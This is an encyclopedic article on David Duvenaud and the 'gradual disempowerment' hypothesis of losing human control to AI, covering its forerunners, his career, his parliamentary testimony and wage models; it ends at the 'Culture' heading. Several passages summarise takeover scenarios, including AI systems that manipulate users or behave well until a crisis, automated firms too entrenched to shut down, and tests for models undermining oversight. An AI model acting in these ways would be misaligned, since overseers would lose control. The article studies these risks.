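# David Duvenaud, the University of Toronto and the idea of gradual disempowerment

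## The claim, its authors and its forerunners

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their civilization even if every artificial intelligence (AI) system did what its user asked. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published it with five co-authors in January 2025. In their account, companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to AI systems because those systems do the work better or more cheaply, until the economy, the state and much of culture can run without human work. They argue that institutions that no longer need people will not serve them for long.

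The six authors first posted the paper online in late January 2025 as a preprint, before peer review. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented a peer-reviewed, eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest venues. ICML uses the label "Position" for papers that defend a point of view instead of reporting a new result. Reviewers of these papers judge whether an argument is good and important enough to discuss, so their acceptance does not confirm that a paper's forecast is correct.

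Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas share first authorship. Kulveit worked at Charles University in Prague, in a group that studies how people and many AI systems interact, and Douglas worked at Telic Research. Nora Ammann was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder of speculative research. Deger Turan ran the forecasting platform Metaculus, and David Krueger taught at the University of Montreal and belonged to Mila, the AI institute there. Duvenaud, who is listed last, had recently returned to the University of Toronto from the AI company Anthropic and was the only one of the six who worked there.

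### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, though usage varies slightly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) uses AGI for AI with capabilities comparable to human intelligence and superintelligence for AI that surpasses it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements would be enough to cause disempowerment, without a sudden leap to either, if they continue until machines are the more competitive choice in almost every role.

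Gradual disempowerment is the slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over societal systems as AI replaces human participation in them. Societal systems are large structures, such as economies, cultures and states, that people influence and that affect their future.

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. Most researchers apply the word only to AI. An AI assistant is misaligned, for example, if it books a more expensive flight than its user wanted in order to please an advertiser. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions too. In their sense, an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want, and a state to the extent that it governs as they want. The hypothesis depends on this wider use, because it means AI systems can be aligned while the economy or the state is not. Suppose a haulage firm asks its AI system to cut costs,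 and the system openly does so by replacing the dispatchers. The system is aligned, because it did what the firm wanted. But if every firm does the same, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

The last term is "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined as a risk where the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Whether a slow loss of influence qualifies depends on the wording in two ways.

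Bostrom's definition has no requirement about speed, and he included a category, "whimpers", for civilizations that decline gradually but irrevocably. Other writers have been stricter. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who took an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event, not a combination of events that together are bad. On Ord's usage, a loss with no decisive moment would not count as an existential catastrophe however bad it became, though that is hardly a reason to worry less about it.

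The other difficulty is whose potential counts. A civilization of thriving machines might realise much of the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life" even if people did not matter in it. Kasirzadeh therefore refers to humanity, for practical reasons and without denying that other beings matter. Kulveit and colleagues also refer to humanity, and they consider its permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in itself. They add that it could plausibly end in extinction, since human flourishing takes a lot of resources and people without influence might not get them.

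### Takeovers and power grabs

Gradual disempowerment is related to two more familiar fears. The first is a sudden AI takeover, in which a machine with the wrong goals overpowers everybody. In Bostrom's example, someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine has not done what its user meant, and proper alignment would have prevented the disaster.

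In a human power grab, the AI may work as intended. Bostrom also imagined a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, so that the world afterwards reflects their peculiar values. This is terrible for everyone else, but a few human beings are still in charge.

The plain-language summary that ICML publishes with *Position* attributes gradual disempowerment to competition. In this account, decision-makers at all levels come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually lose their place to those who do not. Powerful people face this pressure too. A chief executive who insists on human judgement in every large contract will lose business to a rival who lets software settle the terms in seconds, and a minister who keeps human analysts may fear falling behind a neighbouring country that has dispensed with them. Each acts sensibly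 given what the others are doing, so gradual disempowerment can happen without a faulty machine, a scheming group or anyone wanting it.

This affects which remedies are available. Engineers can try to correct a faulty machine before they release it, and courts and constitutions exist partly to stop cliques, but a process made up of millions of reasonable decisions has no culprit to restrain. These dangers are not entirely separate, however. An army that no longer depends on human soldiers is easier for a small group to seize, so a slow loss of influence could well make a fast one easier.

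### Forerunners

Most of the ideas behind gradual disempowerment had been in print for years. The oldest version considered here is the "evolutionary whimper" that Bostrom sketched in an appendix in 2002. In this scenario, machine intelligences and human minds copied onto computers could reproduce almost instantly, so selection among them would work far faster than biological evolution. Some, whom Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on activities that people value but that bring no competitive return. Rivals who spent everything on growth would outcompete them, and the activities that survived might be ones that nobody today would value, perhaps carried out without consciousness. He developed the idea in a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he called one scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers".

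Bostrom also noticed that a group can be outcompeted in two senses. If property rights hold almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own, but it shrinks as a share of the total. If property rights fail, their holdings shrink in absolute terms until the hobbyists die out. The 2025 paper makes the same distinction. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but hold a shrinking share of influence; in absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Bostrom's remedy was to tax the non-hobbyists, but he recognized that a society that declined to levy the tax would outgrow those that did. The policy might therefore work only under what he called a singleton, a world with one independent decision-maker at the highest level.

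In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered AI that replaces human labour and also multiplies quickly. Such AI could bring back the conditions Thomas Malthus described, where a growing population presses against limited resources, but with machines as the growing population. Competition with them could make basic necessities unaffordable for people, who might by then be too weak to defend the property they still had. The argument is about incomes and prices, and culture plays little part in it.

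Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, extended the discussion to government and public reasoning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure and badly for the goals behind them. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. In his scenario, improvements in machine learning widen this gap. Automated law enforcement reduces complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. Human reasoning gradually loses its power to steer society, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The second half of the essay describes a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek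 influence for its own sake behave well only until a crisis.

Christiano's essay closely resembles the 2025 paper, and he himself noted in brackets that none of the concerns was novel. But both halves of the essay describe what happens if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. Its manipulative advisers are misaligned, whereas Kulveit and colleagues hold that people could lose their influence even with honest ones. Much of the later dispute about their paper concerns whether that is so.

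Andrew Critch came nearer to this stronger claim in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes a "production web". Software firms sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and eventually can operate without outside input. They switch to digital currencies because human banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. They also sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to show harm under a competition law built around consumer welfare. By the time people are certain the companies are working against their survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down, and farmland, drinking water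 and finally oxygen run out.

Critch then retold the story with the engineers automated before the managers, and again with banks that modernise and regulators that demand better reports. In that last version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries give way or lose significance. Every version ends the same way. He compared such a process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where one may wander off and another may take the lead, but the group still arrives. He argued that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough, because competitive pressure would lead others to do the same work. However, the companies in his story run on opaque objectives that nobody fully chose, so he had not quite assumed the alignment problem away.

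Two years later Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the production web in *TASRA*, a classification of AI risks to whole societies (Critch and Russell, 2023). They arranged these risks as a decision tree whose first question is whether any unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. Where there is none, they call the risk diffusion of responsibility. They pointed out that an earlier taxonomy had missed this kind of harm because it rested on the assumption that the makers of an AI system share a single intention.

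Kasirzadeh drew the most explicit contrast between fast and slow catastrophe. Her "decisive" hypothesis covers abrupt events, such as a superintelligence pursuing a trivial goal like making paperclips at humanity's expense. Her "accumulative" hypothesis starts from harms that AI ethicists already study, including disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers. Each harm is survivable, but together they weaken institutions and trust until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. This view is attractive partly because it gives researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about extinction a common subject. Her account ends in collapse, whereas societies in the 2025 gradual disempowerment scenario may keep growing, with low crime and efficient public services, while their inhabitants lose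 any means of directing them.

### What the 2025 paper added

Besides naming the idea, Kulveit and colleagues mainly contributed an explanation of why institutions have served people as well as they have. They argue that economies, states and cultures needed human participation to thrive, and that this need was responsible for much of what people tend to credit to elections and consumer choice. If they are right, the danger comes from replacing people at all, and it matters little whether the replacements are honest. None of the forerunners had made the point so generally.

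"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) also extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state together. Korinek and Stiglitz had written about the economy, and Critch's production web consists mostly of companies. The 2025 paper argues that culture and the state are liable to the same process and that losses in one system speed up losses in the others, so a government could not simply be relied on to repair what the market had done. This breadth makes the paper somewhat vague. It describes tendencies, offers no new data and gives no probability for the outcome, whereas Critch's story has identifiable steps that a sceptic can dispute one at a time.

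The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, wrote that he had been trying to make a version of the paper's argument for a while, with little success, and headed his discussion "We Finally Have a Good Paper". He knew of no good solution. The authors wrote in their summary for ICML that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient.

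## From Anthropic back to a chair at Toronto

Duvenaud trained in machine learning, taking his doctorate at the University of Cambridge and then spending just under two years at Harvard as a postdoctoral researcher. He became a professor at the University of Toronto in July 2016, according to his curriculum vitae. The following year he helped found the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research with close ties to industry. His best-known work is on neural ordinary differential equations, neural networks that treat the path from input to output as one continuous change instead of a fixed stack of layers, which helps them model physical and biological processes. The paper on them won a best paper award in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences.

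Accounts differ on when he turned to AI safety. He told Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, that around 2017 he and his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse decided to finally try to contribute, and that both took on doctoral students. His department dates the change to 2022 in *David Duvenaud wins CS-Can*. His record fits both accounts. He helped organise a NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI in 2017, but nearly everything he published over the next five years was general machine learning. In 2023 he and two co-authors proposed a way for a company to prove to an inspector which data it had used to train a model. He described his earlier self to Filan as a mainstream academic interested in AGI, useful to safety researchers mainly for the legitimacy he might lend them.

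From June 2023 to October 2024, Duvenaud worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on what he called an extended sabbatical. He led its five-person alignment evaluations team, which tested whether the company's models could pursue hidden aims, for instance by undermining human oversight or misleading the people who relied on them.

### Why he changed subject

Filan interviewed Duvenaud in the week he finished at Anthropic, about three months before the gradual disempowerment paper appeared. The interview is the best evidence of his reasons, because he gave them before the paper had brought him any attention. When Filan asked what he would do back in Toronto, he said he wanted to work on things that nobody otherwise had an incentive to work on.

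He thought technical alignment fitted that description less well than it used to. When he joined Anthropic, its alignment research was small and experimental, and by the time he left, many people with good judgement and technical skills were doing it. He mentioned a recent essay in which Andrew Critch, who had described the production web three years earlier, said that technical alignment was no longer particularly neglected. Far fewer researchers were working on what people should do after somebody builds AGI.

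He was comparing where one more researcher would help most, not claiming that technical alignment had enough people. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, released in January 2026, he said that society still invests far too little in preventing a sudden loss of control to AI. He thought it invests even less, relative to the need, in the slower problem of gradual disempowerment.

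He added two qualifications that weaken this case somewhat. Progress on the slower problem is much harder, and in one sense the problem is hardly neglected, since almost everyone favours better institutions and many people already work on them. He sees neglect in two narrower areas, designing institutions with the help of language models and designing them on the assumption that machines could replace people altogether. A field may be neglected because nobody has noticed it, or because able people have looked and found no way to begin. In the second case, an extra researcher could well achieve more in a crowded field that has working methods.

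The gamble was smaller for Duvenaud than for most people because he had tenure and a reputation, so he could spend years on a question without risking his job. He told Wiblin that tenure was serving its purpose, and that his university openly encourages professors to use the freedom for bigger and stranger work than usual.

His colleagues have been less encouraging. Many of those who expected AGI fairly soon have left for companies. Jimmy Ba, another Toronto computer scientist, co-founded xAI, and several of Duvenaud's former students work there or at Anthropic or Google. Duvenaud called the result "evaporative cooling", meaning that the machine learning researchers who stay at the university are disproportionately the ones who dismiss the idea. He may well be right about who left, but this explains only part of the disagreement. He says he hears the same doubts from philosophers, statisticians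 and economists, few of whom were likely to leave for an AI company. People who work at AI companies are also a selected group, so their confidence in AGI should be discounted as much as the professors' doubts.

The reason he gives most often is that nobody could tell him what was supposed to happen if technical safety work succeeded. For several years, starting before he went to Anthropic, he had been asking people in the field what the plan was. Even if researchers solved alignment, built a very capable AGI and avoided every catastrophe, humans would still be living in a civilization that no longer needed them. He compared them to residents of an old people's home, whom nobody wishes to harm but who use resources that an industrial economy could put to other purposes.

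Duvenaud later told a parliamentary committee that when he asked engineers what they would do once they had automated their own work, some expected to click "accept suggestion" all day and others looked forward to a holiday. He said these conversations had "radicalized" him. He told Wiblin that he had also put a more political question to people at several AI companies. If a company builds an aligned AGI, the government will presumably ask for a version that never refuses an order. He expected that the company would have to supply it one way or another, and that the AI would then be perfectly aligned to the government.

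An engineer's remark about a holiday is poor evidence that no plan exists. Engineers who build language models are not the obvious people to ask about taxation or constitutional law, and Duvenaud, who asked because he doubted there was an answer, may have been hard to satisfy. But he also asked people at research institutes and in other academic disciplines, and reported that they agreed only that individuals would not be able to compete for much longer. He could also quote the heads of the AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had written that AI would eventually become so cheap and so widely effective that the current economic arrangement would stop making sense. When asked how people would survive economically, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that neither he nor anyone else knew.

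Duvenaud told Wiblin that he was an amateur in all these subjects, and that he had come on the podcast partly because he hoped sociologists, historians and economists would be annoyed enough by his version to produce a better one. He was particularly critical of economists whose models cover machines that make human labour more productive but not machines that replace it.

He also admitted to a weakness for building things, and his greatest fear was that he would get absorbed in enjoyable technical problems and neglect the ones that mattered. At the time he was working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, on a language model trained only on text written before about 1930, which would let them test forecasting methods on events that have already happened. Better forecasts might help people see a loss of influence coming, but he was evidently not sure that he had chosen the project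 for that reason.

### Civilizational alignment

Duvenaud now works mainly on what he calls civilizational alignment. His profile at MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, defines this as understanding what it will take to keep states and institutions aligned to human interests after AGI. This research is about "alignment" in the wide sense that he and his co-authors used in their paper.

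Suppose a pensions ministry hands its decisions to an AI system. A technical alignment researcher would ask whether the system follows the minister's instructions and whether it might be hiding something. Duvenaud would ask why the minister would keep giving instructions that favour pensioners once the state no longer depends on any work done by pensioners or their children.

Duvenaud's question is harder to study. Engineers can run a model thousands of times and correct its behaviour before they release it, but nobody can do this with a country. What counts as success is also less clear than it is for software, because citizens want different things from a state and often change their minds. Duvenaud told Wiblin that one of the main obstacles was defining what it means for a group of people to have agency.

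He thinks the work has a deadline. People now have a lot of influence over their institutions but are bad at coordinating, so they can all see a war or an arms race coming and still fail to prevent it. AI will probably make coordination easier, through better forecasts and agreements that machines could help to enforce, but he argues that it will also reduce people's influence. If coordination improves before they lose that influence, people can help decide how the new institutions will work. Otherwise, the machines or their owners may coordinate without them. This deadline is the main difference between civilizational alignment and ordinary institutional reform, where a country that fails to fix its electoral system this decade can usually try again in the next.

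The term still describes a question more than a method. One University of Toronto event biography credits him with "developing institutional designs for post-AGI futures", which makes the work sound more advanced than his own account does. He told the parliamentary committee that upgrading institutions until they were robustly aligned to people was a huge task that no one knew how to do. He said nobody had ever had to, because states had always needed their citizens.

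### The Schwartz Reisman chairs

When Duvenaud left Anthropic, he already had a new post at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), which studies the ethical and social effects of AI and other new technologies. A 2019 gift to the university from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman made the institute possible. It brings together researchers from many disciplines across the university's three campuses.

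The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield was the institute's first director and the first to hold its chair in technology and society. When her five-year term as chair ended in June 2024, the institute split the chair into two and appointed Duvenaud and Grosse. Their terms run for five years from 1 July 2024, until 2029, according to the institute's announcement, *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024). Both men were working with Anthropic when they were appointed.

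Duvenaud holds a chair at the Schwartz Reisman Institute but does not run it. David Lie, a computer security researcher, became its director on the same day, for a four-year term. The institute has used both "Chair" and "Co-Chair" for Duvenaud in a single article, and he generally calls himself a co-chair, presumably because there are two of them. His profile at LawZero, a non-profit that he advises, lists him as "co-director", which does not match the institute's own account of who its director is. His CV lists the award as the "inaugural" Schwartz Reisman Chair, but Hadfield held the original one, so at most the word can mean that Duvenaud and Grosse were the first to hold the pair.

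Lie said in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that Grosse and Duvenaud would use their chairs to drive the institute's research agenda and share its findings with the world. Lie wanted Toronto to become the leading place in Canada, and perhaps anywhere, for AI safety research. Grosse thought that a university could ask more fundamental questions than a company, including ones that no company needed to answer to reach its goals. Duvenaud hoped that the institute would become a "centre of gravity" where academics, industry and government could meet. It would host visitors and get to know people in law, economics and civil society, so that its researchers would be prepared and credible when governments had to make decisions about AI.

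None of them mentioned gradual disempowerment. The institute introduced Duvenaud as someone who designed tests and safeguards against "catastrophic misalignment", the danger his later paper sets aside for the sake of argument. So the university did not appoint him to promote the hypothesis. But his plan to bring in lawyers and economists happened to suit the hypothesis well, since most of it is about law and economics.

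In his CV Duvenaud values the chair at 500,000 Canadian dollars, and he told the parliamentary committee that part of his research funding comes through SRI. In May 2025 he spoke at the institute's conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, whose *Speakers* page lists him as giving the afternoon keynote on gradual disempowerment. That month he also published an opinion article in *The Guardian* on whether people could stop AI from making them obsolete, and the institute publicised the article and the paper behind it in *Are humans becoming obsolete?* In October 2025 SRI's seminar series and the computer science department jointly presented his lecture on testing language models for dangerous capabilities, which the department announced under its *Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025). He worked on that subject at Anthropic and has evidently not given it up.

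The chair's link to his workshops is less direct. In July 2025, a year into his term, he helped to organise the first workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria. It brought together researchers from several disciplines, as he had said the institute should do. The chair probably gave him time and standing for this work. But his CV lists the workshop as service to the profession and doesn't name SRI or any other sponsor, so the entry alone does not show who paid for it.

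It is even harder to credit the SRI chair with the paper. "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared online nearly seven months after his term began, but he had been asking its central question for years, and his five co-authors worked elsewhere. He also had funding from other sources. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gave him a chair worth 750,000 dollars in 2021 and renewed it for the same amount in 2026, and he has funding through the Vector Institute. He was also connected with SRI before he held its chair, having become a faculty affiliate in 2020. The SRI chair probably did more to spread the idea than to produce it.

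He thinks SRI is a more natural home for this kind of work than Vector. He told the committee that Vector wants to help industry adopt AI as fast as possible, while Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto deep learning pioneer who also sits on SRI's advisory board, warns that the technology may ruin many things. This puts Vector in an awkward position. He said SRI was doing a good job of thinking about the big picture. He belongs to both institutes and both fund him, so he had reason to be polite about each.

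### Advice to Ottawa

The federal government sought his advice soon after the paper came out. In March 2025 the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of Mila, with Duvenaud and Lie among its members. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the responsible ministry, the group had started work in February. It informs the government and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute about the risks of AI systems and helps the institute choose its research priorities.

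According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, researchers such as Bengio and Duvenaud would advise on AI's downsides, while executives from companies such as Cohere would advise on its adoption. Duvenaud had himself advised Cohere until he joined Anthropic. The ministry has since said that a new Prime Minister's National Council on AI will build on the group's work and not replace it. Membership lets Duvenaud present his argument to officials, though they may not accept it.

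Duvenaud has co-directed the AI Safety Foundation since 2024. Since June 2025 he has also been a scientific adviser to LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI.

He put the argument to politicians most directly on 9 March 2026, when he testified in a personal capacity to the House of Commons industry committee at the start of its study of AI. According to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), he told members that language models and their successors were on course to match or beat people in almost all important white-collar and decision-making roles within roughly five to ten years. Somewhat later, he said, almost everyone would become permanently obsolete in the economy, and citizens would become "troublesome wards of the state".

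Duvenaud acknowledged that people had made similar predictions during the Industrial Revolution and been wrong, and that AI would create many new jobs too. But he argued that AI would at some point be able to do those new jobs better as well. He did not support his dates with any model or data, and when the Conservative member Raquel Dancho pressed him on them, he said the timing was really hard to predict. He expected AI to affect employment especially over the next two or three years.

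Duvenaud's best illustration of competitive pressure came from Anthropic, his former employer. When a member asked whether safety mechanisms were adequate, he said that they were for now, because current models could not carry out a patient, long-term plan to take over. He then discussed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published safety commitments that his team's tests had supported. He said the company had intended never to release a model it could not prove was safe, but later realised that it could not prove its models either safe or dangerous, and that stopping alone would destroy the company without helping anyone. It had removed the provision two weeks before the hearing. Duvenaud had left Anthropic well over a year earlier, so he was interpreting the decision from outside, but the events he described closely resemble the process in his paper.

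The hearing itself provided a milder example. Dugan O'Neil, a vice-president of Simon Fraser University, appeared beside Duvenaud and urged Canada to invest in its own supercomputers and help its companies adopt AI, since otherwise it would depend permanently on technology from other countries. This is sensible advice for a country in Canada's position, and Duvenaud had just said that every country would reach the same conclusion.

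He was much less definite about what Parliament should do. When asked about a permanent task force on AGI under the prime minister, he said he had not thought much about it, beyond the need to have experts on call. He called a special committee to follow AI developments the minimum and doubted that it would change much. On legislation, he described two schools of thought. One was not to build AGI, which would require every major power to agree. The other was to rebuild institutions so that, even when they no longer needed their citizens, they could not permanently marginalise them. He said Canada could do little alone because all the important AGI companies were in the United States. He suggested that it try to assemble a coalition of middle powers large enough that the United States and China would have to give it a say.

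## Why economies, cultures and states have served people

Gradual disempowerment is a danger only if people's usefulness has been protecting them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it has, starting from four premises. (Two further claims, on how trouble spreads between systems and where it ends, build on these.)

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
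2. People keep them aligned in two ways: on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these influences will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do and make the outcomes worse.

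Explicit alignment comes from influence people exert on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment arises when a system serves people's interests because it depends on their labour, thought or cooperation. For example, a mining company might build a clinic because sick miners can't dig coal. Nobody had to ask for the clinic, and the owners may not care about the miners. The alignment would be explicit if the miners had won the clinic by striking.

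Explicit and implicit influence are hard to separate in practice. A strike works because the company loses money while the miners stay at home, and it stops working once machines dig the coal. Much explicit influence would therefore fade along with the implicit kind. Voting is a harder case for the argument, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. There the argument has to depend on the officials and soldiers who put election results into effect.

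The claim that these systems are "fairly" aligned is modest. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states have revoked rights, ideologies have driven people to genocide and human trafficking is a large industry today. It argues only that these systems always depended on people, who kept some influence over them, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and added that even the worst governments had killed only a small fraction of their people.

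His own example of the worst case was Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population while living off the forced labour of the rest. Slaveholders also depended on the people they enslaved. Being needed evidently guarantees people very little by itself. They seem to do much better when they can also refuse, by quitting, striking, deserting or emigrating. This partly supports the gradual disempowerment argument, since nobody loses anything when a person refuses to do a job that a machine can do. But it also means that people have done well partly because of the laws and customs that let them refuse, and those might outlast the need for labour.

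Kulveit and colleagues admit that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. It is hard to test for the same reason, but one can look at each system in turn and ask how much of its benefit to people depends on human work.

### The economy

The economy is the easiest of the three to measure. According to Kulveit and colleagues, household spending in the United States makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. So people do most of the buying and also supply labour, the most expensive input to production. Someone in a rich country can reliably get a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages and the customer has wages to spend. The two percentages are connected, since most households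 can spend only because they work.

People also steer the economy deliberately. They boycott companies, give to charity and avoid employers they disapprove of. A company with a bad reputation often has to pay extra for good staff, which mildly penalizes bad behavior, but it would not have to pay extra for AI.

Earlier machines did not end this arrangement because they made workers more productive or took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide which sum to do. Following Korinek and Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also take over such decisions, leaving people without more sophisticated work to move into.

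Many economists object that this is the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. They can also appeal to comparative advantage: even if machines were better at everything, it would pay to use them where their lead was largest and leave the rest to people. Duvenaud accepts this in principle. He told 80,000 Hours that people would always be employable at some wage, but that employing them might not be worth the trouble. Companies would not want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because children are unreliable and need supervision. He expects employers to see all human workers this way eventually, and patients to see a human surgeon as they would now see a surgeon's child holding the scalpel. Wiblin added that machines might do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. The wage that comparative advantage guarantees could therefore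 be too low to live on.

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures that would push companies towards AI. The most obvious is competition, because a company that insists on human judgement is at a disadvantage when its rivals do not. Another is scalability. A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, whereas a company with one good AI system can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power, so investors will favour businesses built around AI.

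A company that employs people also has to pay minimum wages, social security contributions and payroll taxes and meet safety standards, while almost none of this applies to software. "Gradual Disempowerment" said that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum", which was an exaggeration even in January 2025, because the European Union had already passed its AI Act. But that law deals mostly with the risks of AI systems and does little to make them as expensive as employees.

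The last pressure is disinvestment in human skills. If students expect AI to do a job by the time they graduate, they will not train for it, and companies will not train them either. A law firm that stops hiring juniors because software can draft contracts will have no experienced partners in fifteen years, and will need the software even more. This can happen even if people overestimated AI to begin with. Of the four pressures, regulatory gaps look easiest for a government to remove, since it could tax AI and human labour equally, but it can do much less about the low cost of copying software.

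Some invented numbers illustrate how these pressures could affect incomes. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year, and workers receive 60% of them. If AI then raises output to 400 units while labour's share falls to 5%, workers' total income falls from 60 units to 20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 20 |
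| Income of owners | 40 | 380 |

Output has quadrupled and wages have fallen by two-thirds. At the new level of output, workers would be worse off than before if their share fell below 15%, since 15% of 400 is the 60 they started with. Cheaper goods do not change this, because the figures in the table are amounts of goods and services, not dollars. Households could make up the loss if they owned enough of the AI or if the state paid them an income, but they would then depend on others continuing to respect their ownership or provide the income.

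### Why wages might rise before they collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* includes a graph of how automation might affect wages. In the graph, wages rise for some years and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. It is a simplified version of simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) studied what happens to wages as automation nears completion.

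Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines or people can do the tasks below a certain threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises as computing improves. The tasks are complements, so more of one does not easily make up for a shortage of another, just as extra lorries do not help a haulage firm that has run out of drivers.

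Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable, because everything still depends on them. But it also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which pulls their wages down. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second later.

In the model, workers lose their advantage when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital (in effect, machines) and *L* is the amount of labour, measured in comparable units. Past that point, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everybody, so some people have to compete with machines for work that either can do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. The threshold is half of all tasks if there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and about 91% if there is ten times as much capital as labour.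 In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages seem to grow exponentially until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%.

Rising wages would therefore not show that workers were safe, and a government that waited for wages to fall might have very little time to act.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, however, and wages do not collapse in all of them.

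| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise indefinitely as output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

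Whether wages rise or collapse depends on what Korinek and Suh call a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. New machines and factories make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages can keep rising if people save and invest fast enough. If some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values imply that faster automation speeds up wage growth until 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow in the long run, but more slowly, and above 18% they collapse. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save.

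Kulveit and colleagues based their graph on the scenarios in which machines can eventually do everything. It shows what would follow if they are right about AI, so it is not evidence that they are right. Korinek and Suh took their timelines of 20 and 5 years from a single estimate that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. But in his plainer summary of the work, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek points out that wages may decline if automation goes too quickly, even if machines never take over every task.

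When Korinek and Suh added to their model a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, and gave it a tenth of total income, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour lost its advantage after 25 years. But wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do those jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". Slowing automation would also help workers but reduce output.

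With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages collapse to slightly more than a third of their original level and stay there, while the economy grows by 18% a year and labour's share of it shrinks towards zero. The model contains a single representative household that owns all the capital and labour, so it gets steadily richer and has no reason to mind its lower wages. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and many own almost none. The model therefore supports the claim that people could lose their place as workers, but the claim that they would also lose control of the economy needs a separate argument about ownership.

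### Culture

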